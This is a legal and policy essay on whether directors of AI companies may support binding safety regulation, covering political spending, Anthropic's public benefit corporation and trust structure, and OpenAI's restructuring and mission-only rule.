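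In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) went much further, saying that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. By October its representatives were quietly pitching their own bill in Congress, according to a Politico report that Lansing discusses in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026). Lansing is skeptical of the company's motives and points out that in 2024 it publicly opposed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that the governor later vetoed.

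OpenAI moved further, from asking for protection against state rules to asking for national ones. On September 9, 2026, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), these would include independent assessment, incident reporting and a check of each model's alignment before release. OpenAI backed four California bills at the same time. Six days later it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first endorsement of a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of that month's Senate talks on an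 AI bill.

In November 2026, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al.) compared the main policy statements of five companies. Its source for Microsoft dates from 2023.

| Company | What it has proposed | What it opposes or leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block their release | Opposes a federal law that overrides stricter state laws |
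| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing center, plus independent audits | Leaves open whether the center could stop a release |
| Google | Self-certification to an industry-funded body under government supervision, plus annual audits | Prefers certification to a discretionary power to block |
| Microsoft | Licenses for advanced models and for the data centers that train them | Criticizes the current patchwork of rules |
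| Meta | Government access to partly trained models and to technical staff | Opposes review before release |

Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, made the proposal closest to Northlake's bill. A policy paper costs far less than a $20 million campaign, so the proposal does not prove that Microsoft would spend heavily to get such a law. But Google's parent and Meta are also ordinary corporations, and they disagree about whether a developer should have to certify a model before release. The duty to stockholders evidently allows both positions.

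The companies also disagree about particular bills. Massachusetts considered requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic took the opposite side from Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

### Where the political money came from

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, on February 12, 2026, and another $20 million on July 21. Each gift equaled the amount Northlake is considering spending. Anthropic said the group could not use either gift to influence the election of candidates. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million before the second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

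Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, and it planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

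Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts political giving by AI developers and key individuals at more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections. That total is a poor guide to what boards think their duties require, because it combines company money with personal money, and gifts from supporters of regulation with gifts from opponents. Directors' duties do not govern how individuals spend their own money, so corporate law cannot explain the personal gifts.

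The money bought less influence than the donors hoped. The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's count. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races as of late October. That month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

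Elections differ from legislative campaigns, but Northlake's board should still be suspicious of its five-point estimate. If voters resent the company's involvement, the campaign could make the bill less likely to pass. The campaign's expected benefits would then become expected losses, on top of the $20 million Northlake spent.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic described the downside of its political positions in unusual detail. It warned investors that a political backlash could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff, as Stanciuc reported. The company expects to continue its political activity regardless.

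Anthropic also told investors, in passages that Lansing quotes, that the rules it advocates could "increase our compliance burdens" or "slow our growth relative to competitors". The second warning is hard to reconcile with the argument about a level playing field, because a law that burdened every developer equally should not make Anthropic fall behind. Perhaps the company expects some rivals to escape the rules or to comply more cheaply.

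Companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to guard against later claims that they hid something, so the warning is not evidence that backlash is likely. Anthropic's best-known fight with the government, over military use of its models, also began with limits it placed on its own product, not with its support for a bill. Still, the warning shows that a company can openly support costly rules while offering its shares to the public. Investors who buy after reading it will have trouble arguing that the company's advocacy surprised them.

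Northlake should also include backlash in its calculation. Like goodwill, backlash comes from the campaign, whether or not the bill passes. If the law cuts the risk of ruin by 3 percentage points, the campaign has an expected net value of $115 million. A 50 percent chance of losing government work worth $300 million would cost $150 million on average, enough to turn that gain into a loss.

### Laws that are harder to justify

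Some laws that are easy to defend to stockholders are hard to defend to anyone else. Suppose that a license costs every developer $2 billion a year, regardless of size. Northlake can afford that but a startup cannot, so the law might protect Northlake from its most dangerous future competitors. If that protection preserved 2.5 percent of Northlake's value, the law would cover its cost to the company even if it prevented no accidents. Directors' duties to stockholders do not stop a board from supporting such a law, although antitrust law limits the agreements Northlake may make with its rivals.

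Critics of corporate support for regulation often suspect this motive. Stanciuc said of OpenAI's September proposal that a company asking for regulation "is usually asking to be regulated in a particular way". Independent assessments and evaluations before release are easier for a company with OpenAI's resources than for a new one. Anthropic says that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Whether or not the criticism is right, it contradicts the claim that a board would betray its stockholders by supporting regulation, because it accuses the companies of supporting regulation to benefit stockholders.

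A law that binds only its supporter is much harder to justify. If the licensing requirement applied only above a level of computing power that Northlake alone had reached, rivals would bear none of the cost, and the law would not prevent their accidents. Northlake could run the same tests voluntarily and stop if they proved useless. The board would need to show that the whole 2.5 points could come from Northlake's own models, or that a binding law had some advantage over a promise. For example, customers might trust a legal requirement more than a company policy, or legislators might accept this law instead of a worse one.

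The hardest case is a law that would end the company's main business. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw both AI far more capable than humans and systems with certain precursor traits, and it would pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

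Suppose such a ban would destroy four fifths of Northlake's value, or $400 billion. To break even, it would have to cut the risk of total loss by 80 percentage points. If the risk were 25 percent, the top of Amodei's range, removing it entirely would be worth only $125 billion to stockholders. So a director could sincerely believe that AI has a one in four chance of killing everyone and still be unable to defend the ban as an investment. Counting the stockholders' interest in staying alive would change the answer, but in the Meta case Vice Chancellor Laster treated stockholders as investors in one company, which leaves little room for their other interests. A judge would be very unlikely to penalize directors for counting that interest, though no Delaware judge appears to have faced the question.

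The board might have a better argument if the ban reached only future systems, because a ban that also covered today's products would leave Northlake with nothing to sell. AI companies spend heavily on new models largely because their rivals do, and a ban on everyone would let Northlake keep selling its existing products without that expense. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A universal ban would end that plan, but it would also remove the threat from rivals.

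Delaware requires a stockholder vote before a company dissolves or sells substantially all of its assets, but not before it lobbies for a law that would have much the same effect. A prudent board would probably ask the stockholders anyway.

### How a judge would treat the business case

If a stockholder sued over the licensing campaign, a judge applying the business judgment rule would not normally question the 10 percent discount rate or hold a trial on whether licensing cuts the risk by 2 or 3 points. The directors do not strictly need a number, but they should calculate one anyway, partly because they may find that the law is a bad bargain.

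If nobody can measure the risk, this deference makes it easy for directors who want the law for moral reasons to assume a cut of 3 points and call their position a business decision. Doing so would still be bad faith, even if they got away with it.

A stockholder would look for signs that the board had invented its reason, such as evidence that the finance staff prepared the estimate after the vote or that the chief executive told them what answer to reach. It would be even more damaging if Northlake's lobbying file put the risk of ruin at 6 percent while the company assured investors and insurers that the risk was negligible, because a judge would wonder which statement the directors believed. Anthropic is less open to a charge of inconsistency, since it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus.

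Many directors who support a safety law will want to protect the public and also sincerely expect the company to benefit. Courts have tolerated such mixed motives. In *Kelly v. Bell*, U.S. Steel's directors won even though the company had made its tax payments partly out of a sense of responsibility to local communities.

In *Cheff v. Mathes* (1964), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a more suspicious mix of motives. The directors of Holland Furnace had used company money to buy out a hostile investor, which also protected their own positions. The court wrote that the spending would be improper if the directors had acted "solely or primarily" to stay in office, but it upheld the purchase because they had reasonable grounds to think the investor threatened the business. That test comes from fights over control, where judges are more suspicious than usual. A Northlake director who hopes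 to prevent a disaster and honestly expects stockholders to gain as well should have an easier time defending the decision.

She should still be careful how she explains her support. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action, it said of the policies it was supporting, "Nor are they for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer". Anthropic was responding to the suspicion that it wanted rules that suited itself, and as a public benefit corporation it has to consider more than its stockholders' finances. If she said the same about Northlake, a stockholder's lawyer would quote it on the first page of the complaint, and the directors would need minutes showing how they expected the law to help the company too.

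## Public benefit corporations and the case of Anthropic

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may openly accept a loss to stockholders for the sake of a public purpose. Northlake's candid board got into legal trouble for doing this. Premise 1, that directors must serve stockholders' financial interests, is incomplete for a PBC because its directors must weigh those interests against others. But Delaware law leaves the weighing almost entirely to the directors, who may also lawfully oppose a safety law.

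### How the statute works

Delaware has allowed PBCs since August 1, 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*. They follow the ordinary corporate rules except where sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* change them. A PBC's charter must state that it is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. A benefit is defined broadly as any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Making AI accidents less likely would easily qualify.

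Under section 365, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. The statute does not weight or rank these interests. Directors must consider all three, but they may decide that one outweighs the others in a particular case.

The same section protects directors from challenges to how they strike that balance. A director satisfies her duties to the company and its stockholders if she is informed, has no conflict of interest, and makes a decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A stockholder who challenges the decision on its merits must therefore show that no sensible person would approve it, which is about as hard as proving corporate waste.

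At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on how well it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The report must set out the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the relevant facts and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and standards and then judges its own success. The company does not have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

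Anthropic goes further than the minimum by making its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and planning to issue one every year. One of the five goals in the report is that "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law". This goal would help the directors if a stockholder complained that lobbying for a licensing law was unrelated to the company's purpose, because the company has said publicly that it counts such laws as progress.

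### The 2020 amendments

Just before 2020, a company needed the votes of two thirds of its stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. Stockholders who objected could often demand appraisal, in which a court values their shares and the company pays them that amount in cash. Section 363 covered these votes and appraisal rights in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017). It now only restricts mergers with nonprofits.

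An ordinary corporation can therefore become a PBC if its board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power approves. Veeva Systems, a software company, did so in 2021 when it was already publicly traded, as ABC News noted. A PBC can give up that status by the same majority unless its charter sets a higher one, so the amendments made a public purpose easier both to adopt and to drop.

They also reduced the legal risk for directors of public benefit corporations. Most directors own shares in their company, so a critic could have argued that they were biased in every decision about how much profit to give up. Owning shares now counts as a conflict of interest in those decisions only if it would also be one at an ordinary corporation.

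Directors without a conflict of interest who fail to balance interests properly are also not treated as acting in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of exculpation and the reimbursement of legal expenses. Since 2020, this protection has applied unless a PBC's charter removes it, whereas previously a PBC had to write it into its charter.

### Who can sue over the balance

Only stockholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's stock or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2018) set the same thresholds but mentioned only derivative suits. Since the 2020 amendments, the thresholds have applied to every kind of lawsuit to enforce the requirement.

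Since Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, shareholders have needed only $2 million of its stock to sue over its balancing. Before that, they needed 2 percent of the company. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, that is $20 billion, ten thousand times the current threshold, and very few investors own that much. A large pension fund could now qualify with a tiny fraction of its assets, and forty people with $50,000 of stock each could sue together. Small activist groups would still struggle. The National Center for Public Policy Research held about $6,000 of stock when it sued Starbucks, and it would need more than 330 allies with equal stakes to sue Anthropic.

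Getting into court is much easier than winning. In a derivative suit, the plaintiffs must generally have owned shares at the time of the decision they are challenging. They must also satisfy the demand rule, which requires them to ask the board to bring the claim first. Stockholders of an ordinary corporation can avoid this rule by showing that at least half the directors probably acted in bad faith. At a PBC, directors without a conflict who strike a bad balance are not acting in bad faith, so an exculpation clause would protect them from damages and the board would usually keep control of the claim. A judge could still grant an injunction, but would apply the lenient test in section 365.

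No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a PBC's directors balanced these interests properly. A 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, found very little public litigation against directors over corporate purpose of any kind. Lawyers can be fairly confident about the easy cases because the statute gives directors so much latitude, but nobody knows how a judge would treat a board that sacrificed, for example, half the company's value.

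### Northlake as a PBC

Suppose Northlake's stockholders had voted to make it a PBC, with the safe development of advanced AI as its public benefit. The board considers the same $20 million campaign for the licensing bill and expects it to cost stockholders about $635 million.

In a PBC, the candid directors could approve the campaign and record the expected loss, but they should change how their minutes describe it. They had written that the loss to stockholders did not matter. PBC directors still have to weigh that loss, so they should write that it matters but that they consider protecting the public more important.

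| What the board does | Ordinary Northlake | Northlake as a PBC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backs the bill and expects stockholders to gain | Lawful | Lawful |
| Backs the bill and accepts a $635 million loss for the public's sake, after weighing it | Serious risk of a finding of bad faith | Lawful |
| Backs the bill in a five-minute call with no estimate | Probably careless, but damages are unlikely | Probably careless, and section 365 does not protect the decision |
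| Opposes the bill after studying its effects on stockholders and the public | Lawful | Lawful |
| Sells the company to a lower bidder who supports the bill | Breach | Probably lawful if the board weighed the lower price |

For most decisions, the PBC form gives Northlake's directors little they did not already have. It matters much more when they have no business case for a decision.

The proposed ban on superintelligence is the clearest example. An ordinary board could not defend it as an investment, but PBC directors can consider the lives of people who own no shares. Many people of ordinary, sound judgment would give up $400 billion of Northlake's value to remove a one-in-four chance that AI kills everyone, so the decision would probably pass the statutory test. The directors would still need to be well informed about the risk, and they might lose their seats at the next election.

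### Freedom to oppose the bill

The same protection covers PBC directors who spend the $20 million fighting the licensing bill. They might think licensing would delay medical research or give the lead to less careful developers abroad. Both concerns involve the public's interests as well as Northlake's. If the directors honestly believe either one, have studied the question and have no conflict of interest, a judge would almost certainly uphold their decision.

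Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which is broad enough that a director could use it to argue for or against nearly any AI bill. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. A narrower purpose, such as getting Congress to pass a licensing law by 2030, would give directors less room, but a company would be rash to put that in its charter.

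Members of the public cannot sue the directors for neglecting their interests. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company affects them or because they stand to gain from its public benefit. If Northlake helped defeat the bill and one of its models later disabled a hospital's computers, the patients might sue over the accident but could not sue the directors for giving their safety too little weight. Northlake's stockholders could bring that claim, but those who had profited from the bill's defeat would have little reason to.

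### Who controls Anthropic

The law leaves so much to the directors that it matters a great deal who chooses them. Anthropic divides that power between its founders and a trust. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, earlier investors and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
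| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

The trust appoints and can remove four of the board's seven directors, while the founders' share determines who fills the other three seats (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). A decision like Northlake's would go to the whole board, so the trust's directors could approve it over the founders' objections.

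The founders have more control over other matters. Mergers and most charter amendments need a stockholder vote as well as the board's approval. For Anthropic to stop being a PBC, for example, its board would have to propose the change, and the founders could then approve it with their own votes, unless the charter requires more than a majority. Public holders of Class A shares could neither force the change nor block it.

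The founders have this power while owning a fairly small part of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares in a charitable fund make up about 5 percent of Anthropic. These figures imply that each founder owns roughly 1.4 percent of the company and all seven together about a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but that would not reduce their 50.1 percent of the vote.

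If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

In its filing, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The founders' control makes it much harder for impatient investors to push out executives who support costly regulation. But founders often keep control for less noble reasons. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders would also keep their votes if they came to care less about safety.

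### The trustees

The trust is supposed to guard against that. It has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. Lichtenberg lists the trustees as the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

In 2025 the Harvard chapter described the original trustees as largely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. That description no longer fits the trustees well. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, though Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise.

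Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the arrangement. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

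The trust also took longer than expected to gain a board majority. When the lawyers described it in 2023, Anthropic had five directors, and the trust was to elect one at first and eventually three. The Harvard chapter predicted that the trust would control the board by 2025 at the latest. An anonymous blog post, *the trust*, dates the majority to April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board.

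The trust's majority on the board lasted only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, so the trust gave up control of the board by not filling the seat.

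### How to override the trust

Anthropic's investors can apparently no longer override the trust, although older descriptions say they can. In the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe that protected stockholders, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. In late 2025, a change required either 85 percent of the voting stock or a combination of 75 percent of the founders' shares, half of the first series of preferred stock and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter of Harvard Law School called the arrangement a "kill switch" for investors.

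Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and the blogger loops found nothing in the new version that let stockholders override the trust on their own. Stockholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. loops inferred that any power to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

According to Mowshowitz, the terms for the public offering let the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That would explain why employees get a special class of stock that votes only on limited matters. It also means that a hedge fund can't buy up Class A shares and remove the trustees to raise profits, which was a reasonable worry about the older terms. However, the trustees are supposed to be a check on Anthropic's management, and they would now be vulnerable to an alliance between management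 and staff.

There is less protection against trustees who do too little. Morley and colleagues wrote that the terms of the trust can be enforced by Anthropic and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. According to the Harvard chapter, stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company but presumably would not sue trustees who let it follow an unsafe but profitable strategy.

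### An excuse removed

Defenders of public benefit corporations say the form stops directors from using the law as an excuse. Stavros Gadinis made this point about Twitter's sale to Elon Musk, telling the Associated Press, "This is the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid."

Suppose a careless rival offers $520 billion for Northlake and a careful one offers $500 billion. An ordinary board that had decided to sell for cash would have to accept the higher offer. PBC directors could reject it, so they could not blame their fiduciary duties if they sold to the careless rival.

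The argument is weaker for lobbying, where ordinary directors already have most of the freedom they need. Scholars cited in the Harvard chapter call the PBC form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who consider the public. They are mostly right about boards that can give a business reason for their decisions. But the PBC form still helps directors who admit that stockholders will lose, and cautious directors benefit from plain statutory permission to consider other people.

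Critics reply that directors have gained freedom without becoming accountable for how they use it. A PBC's intended beneficiaries cannot sue, and the stockholders who can sue face a test that is very deferential to directors. Lévesque thinks that profit takes priority whatever the legal form. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive. Other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic and offer little guidance.

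Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object on investors' behalf that Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions from people who want a profit and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much of it to sacrifice. Their title refers to the ice cream maker whose independent board fought with its owner, Unilever. Fortune (2026) counted only three companies that had ever put such guardians inside a for-profit business, and wrote that one had failed spectacularly and another had already gone through one crisis. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern. But Fried and Reiter's objection is hard to reconcile with the critics' view that such guardians always give in to profit, since investors would have no reason to fear guardians who never sacrificed any.

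In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (November 2026) discussed the prospectus with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights. One topic was what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The PBC statute cannot do this alone, because it protects directors who abandon an expensive precaution as well as those who keep it. Anthropic is relying on the trustees and founders to make the commitment last.

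### Amoral drift

The most detailed argument that this will fail starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies gradually lose their social commitments. As the Harvard chapter presents it, the theory has four premises:

1. Investors care about the harm a company does only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.
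2. In a company with many stockholders, one person's decision hardly affects the outcome, so even decent investors will sell to a bidder who plans to raise profits by doing harm.
3. Directors who want to keep control will adopt the harmful strategy themselves before a bidder appears.
4. Directors also believe that they have a duty to maximize stockholder value, so the drift happens even without a bidder.

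Hart and Zingales regard the belief in premise 4 as a mistake about the law. If they are right, the claim that corporate law forbids AI companies from supporting regulation could do some damage just because directors believe it. The PBC form is a good remedy for that mistake. Anthropic is also protected from the bidder, who cannot win a stockholder vote while the founders hold 50.1 percent. Hart and Zingales suggested protective charter provisions, unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations, and Anthropic has a version of each.

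The Harvard chapter argues that this solves the wrong problem, because the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers with a large stake in the company's future profits. AI companies depend on scarce researchers and on computing power from a few large firms, so superstakeholders can get their way without a vote by threatening to leave or stop cooperating. The chapter's main evidence is that OpenAI's employees and Microsoft got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023, days after the board fired him.

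That episode shows that employees and a supplier can defeat a board, but it is weaker evidence that they do so for profit at the expense of safety. Stokel-Walker noted that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Employees may have acted partly out of loyalty to Altman, and staff at another company might threaten to leave because it was being reckless.

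The argument about suppliers looks stronger for Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting stock in Anthropic, but they also sell it computing power, which gives them influence even without votes. The argument would be more convincing with an example of a supplier using that influence to change a company's position on a bill.

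How hard employees would push against a law depends on how much money it would cost them. A researcher with $10 million in Northlake stock would lose about $12,700 on average from the licensing campaign, and about $246,000 if the bill passed without benefiting the company. Someone who took the job partly because she worried about AI might well accept those losses, but the ban on superintelligence would cost the same researcher $8 million. If Northlake had a trust like Anthropic's, and employees could help the founders overrule it, the trustees would be least secure when they most needed to resist the staff's financial interests.

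## OpenAI's capped profit, nonprofit control and mission-only rule

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests, whereas directors of other public benefit corporations must balance those interests against the public's. If a position on a safety bill counts as a safety and security issue, OpenAI's board could breach its duty by opposing the bill to save stockholders money. This is the opposite of the usual claim that corporate law stops companies from supporting such bills. OpenAI has had three legal structures since 2015, and all three left its directors free to support binding regulation.

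### A charity with no stockholders

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab. The certificate it filed in Delaware on December 8, 2015 created a corporation without stock, according to the copy it supplied when it registered as a charity in California (OpenAI, 2017). With no stockholders to serve, its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose. *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain quotes that purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Not For Private Gain is a group of lawyers, former OpenAI staff and other advocates who campaigned against the company's later restructuring.

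The people a charity is supposed to help usually cannot sue its directors. In Delaware, the attorney general represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". If Northlake had been a nonprofit like this, its board could have backed the licensing bill without considering profit, within tax law's limits on lobbying by charities. But it would have needed donors to pay for its research, and OpenAI decided that donations would not be enough to fund its own.

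### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, and it later ran the business through a limited liability company (LLC). This let investors earn a return, but they did not choose the people in charge. The nonprofit's board kept control because the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, the company that managed the business.

Delaware law lets the owners of a partnership or an LLC use their agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate the fiduciary duties of whoever runs the business, whereas a corporation's charter cannot eliminate the directors' duty of loyalty. The usual duties apply unless the agreement changes them. The agreement cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which prevents one party from exploiting a gap in the contract to deprive another of what they clearly bargained for. If the agreement eliminates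 fiduciary duties, an investor who objects to a decision may have to show that it broke the agreement or exploited a gap in it.

OpenAI kept the duties but, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), changed them by contract to match the nonprofit's. OpenAI published only part of the operating agreement. In that part, the company's duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The Charter is a public statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. Under an agreement like this, Northlake's candid board could have recorded that investors would lose $635 million and that this did not matter, because the investors would have accepted those terms when they invested.

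OpenAI also capped investors' returns. It announced in 2019 that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that it expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any profit above an investor's cap would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose an investor had put $1 billion into Northlake in exchange for 30 percent of its profits, capped at 100 times the investment. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the company will eventually pay out profits equal to its $500 billion value. The investor's share would be $150 billion, but the cap would limit the investor to $100 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $50 billion. If the licensing law then reduced Northlake's value by $12.3 billion, the 30 percent share would shrink by about $3.7 billion. The investor would still receive $100 billion, so the nonprofit would bear that entire loss. If the investor were instead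 entitled to only 10 percent of the profits, or $50 billion, the cap would not apply and the law would cost the investor about $1.2 billion.

The cap could therefore make investors indifferent to a costly safety law, but only after the company had become enormously successful. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its later caps, so outsiders cannot tell how many investors were close to theirs.

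The 2019 structure left OpenAI free to support or oppose regulation. While the same operating agreement was in force, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, and the company opposed California's SB 53 in 2025.

### The attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a PBC that the nonprofit would not control. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working in areas such as health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, were already reviewing the company's plans. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI (2025) told California that the nonprofit would stay in control of the PBC.

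Not For Private Gain replied that nonprofit control would not be enough. Directors the nonprofit appoints to the PBC have the same duty to balance competing interests as any other PBC director. If the nonprofit fired a director for putting profit first, the replacement might feel obliged to make the same choice. The group asked the attorneys general to require a charter provision that would put the mission first in everything the PBC's directors and officers did.

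They secured a narrower version. On October 27, 2025, California Attorney General's Office (2025) set out its conditions in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, and Delaware announced similar ones the next day. The main conditions were these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a special class of stock, and it can also remove them.
- The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and uses the principles in the OpenAI Charter to carry it out.
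- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors consider only the mission.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, and at least one other nonprofit director had to do the same within a year.
- A majority of the PBC's directors are independent, although the PBC's board decides who qualifies.
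- The PBC publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit notifies the attorneys general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material cut in its own special rights.

When the restructuring took effect on October 28, the nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the caps. In exchange, it received a 26 percent stake in the PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft now owns 27 percent, according to Fortune (2026). A safety law that reduced the company's value would therefore hurt investors and the nonprofit in proportion to their shares.

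### What the mission-only rule requires

Under the rule as worded in the California memorandum, the PBC's board must "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers all decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role.

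According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the provision is in Article III of the PBC's charter. It relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, under which the board manages the company except as the statute or the charter provides otherwise. OpenAI used that exception to limit what its directors may consider.

The candid board's minutes would be risky at an ordinary corporation and would need rewording at an ordinary PBC. But they come close to what the mission-only rule requires, because under that rule directors must not consider the loss to stockholders.

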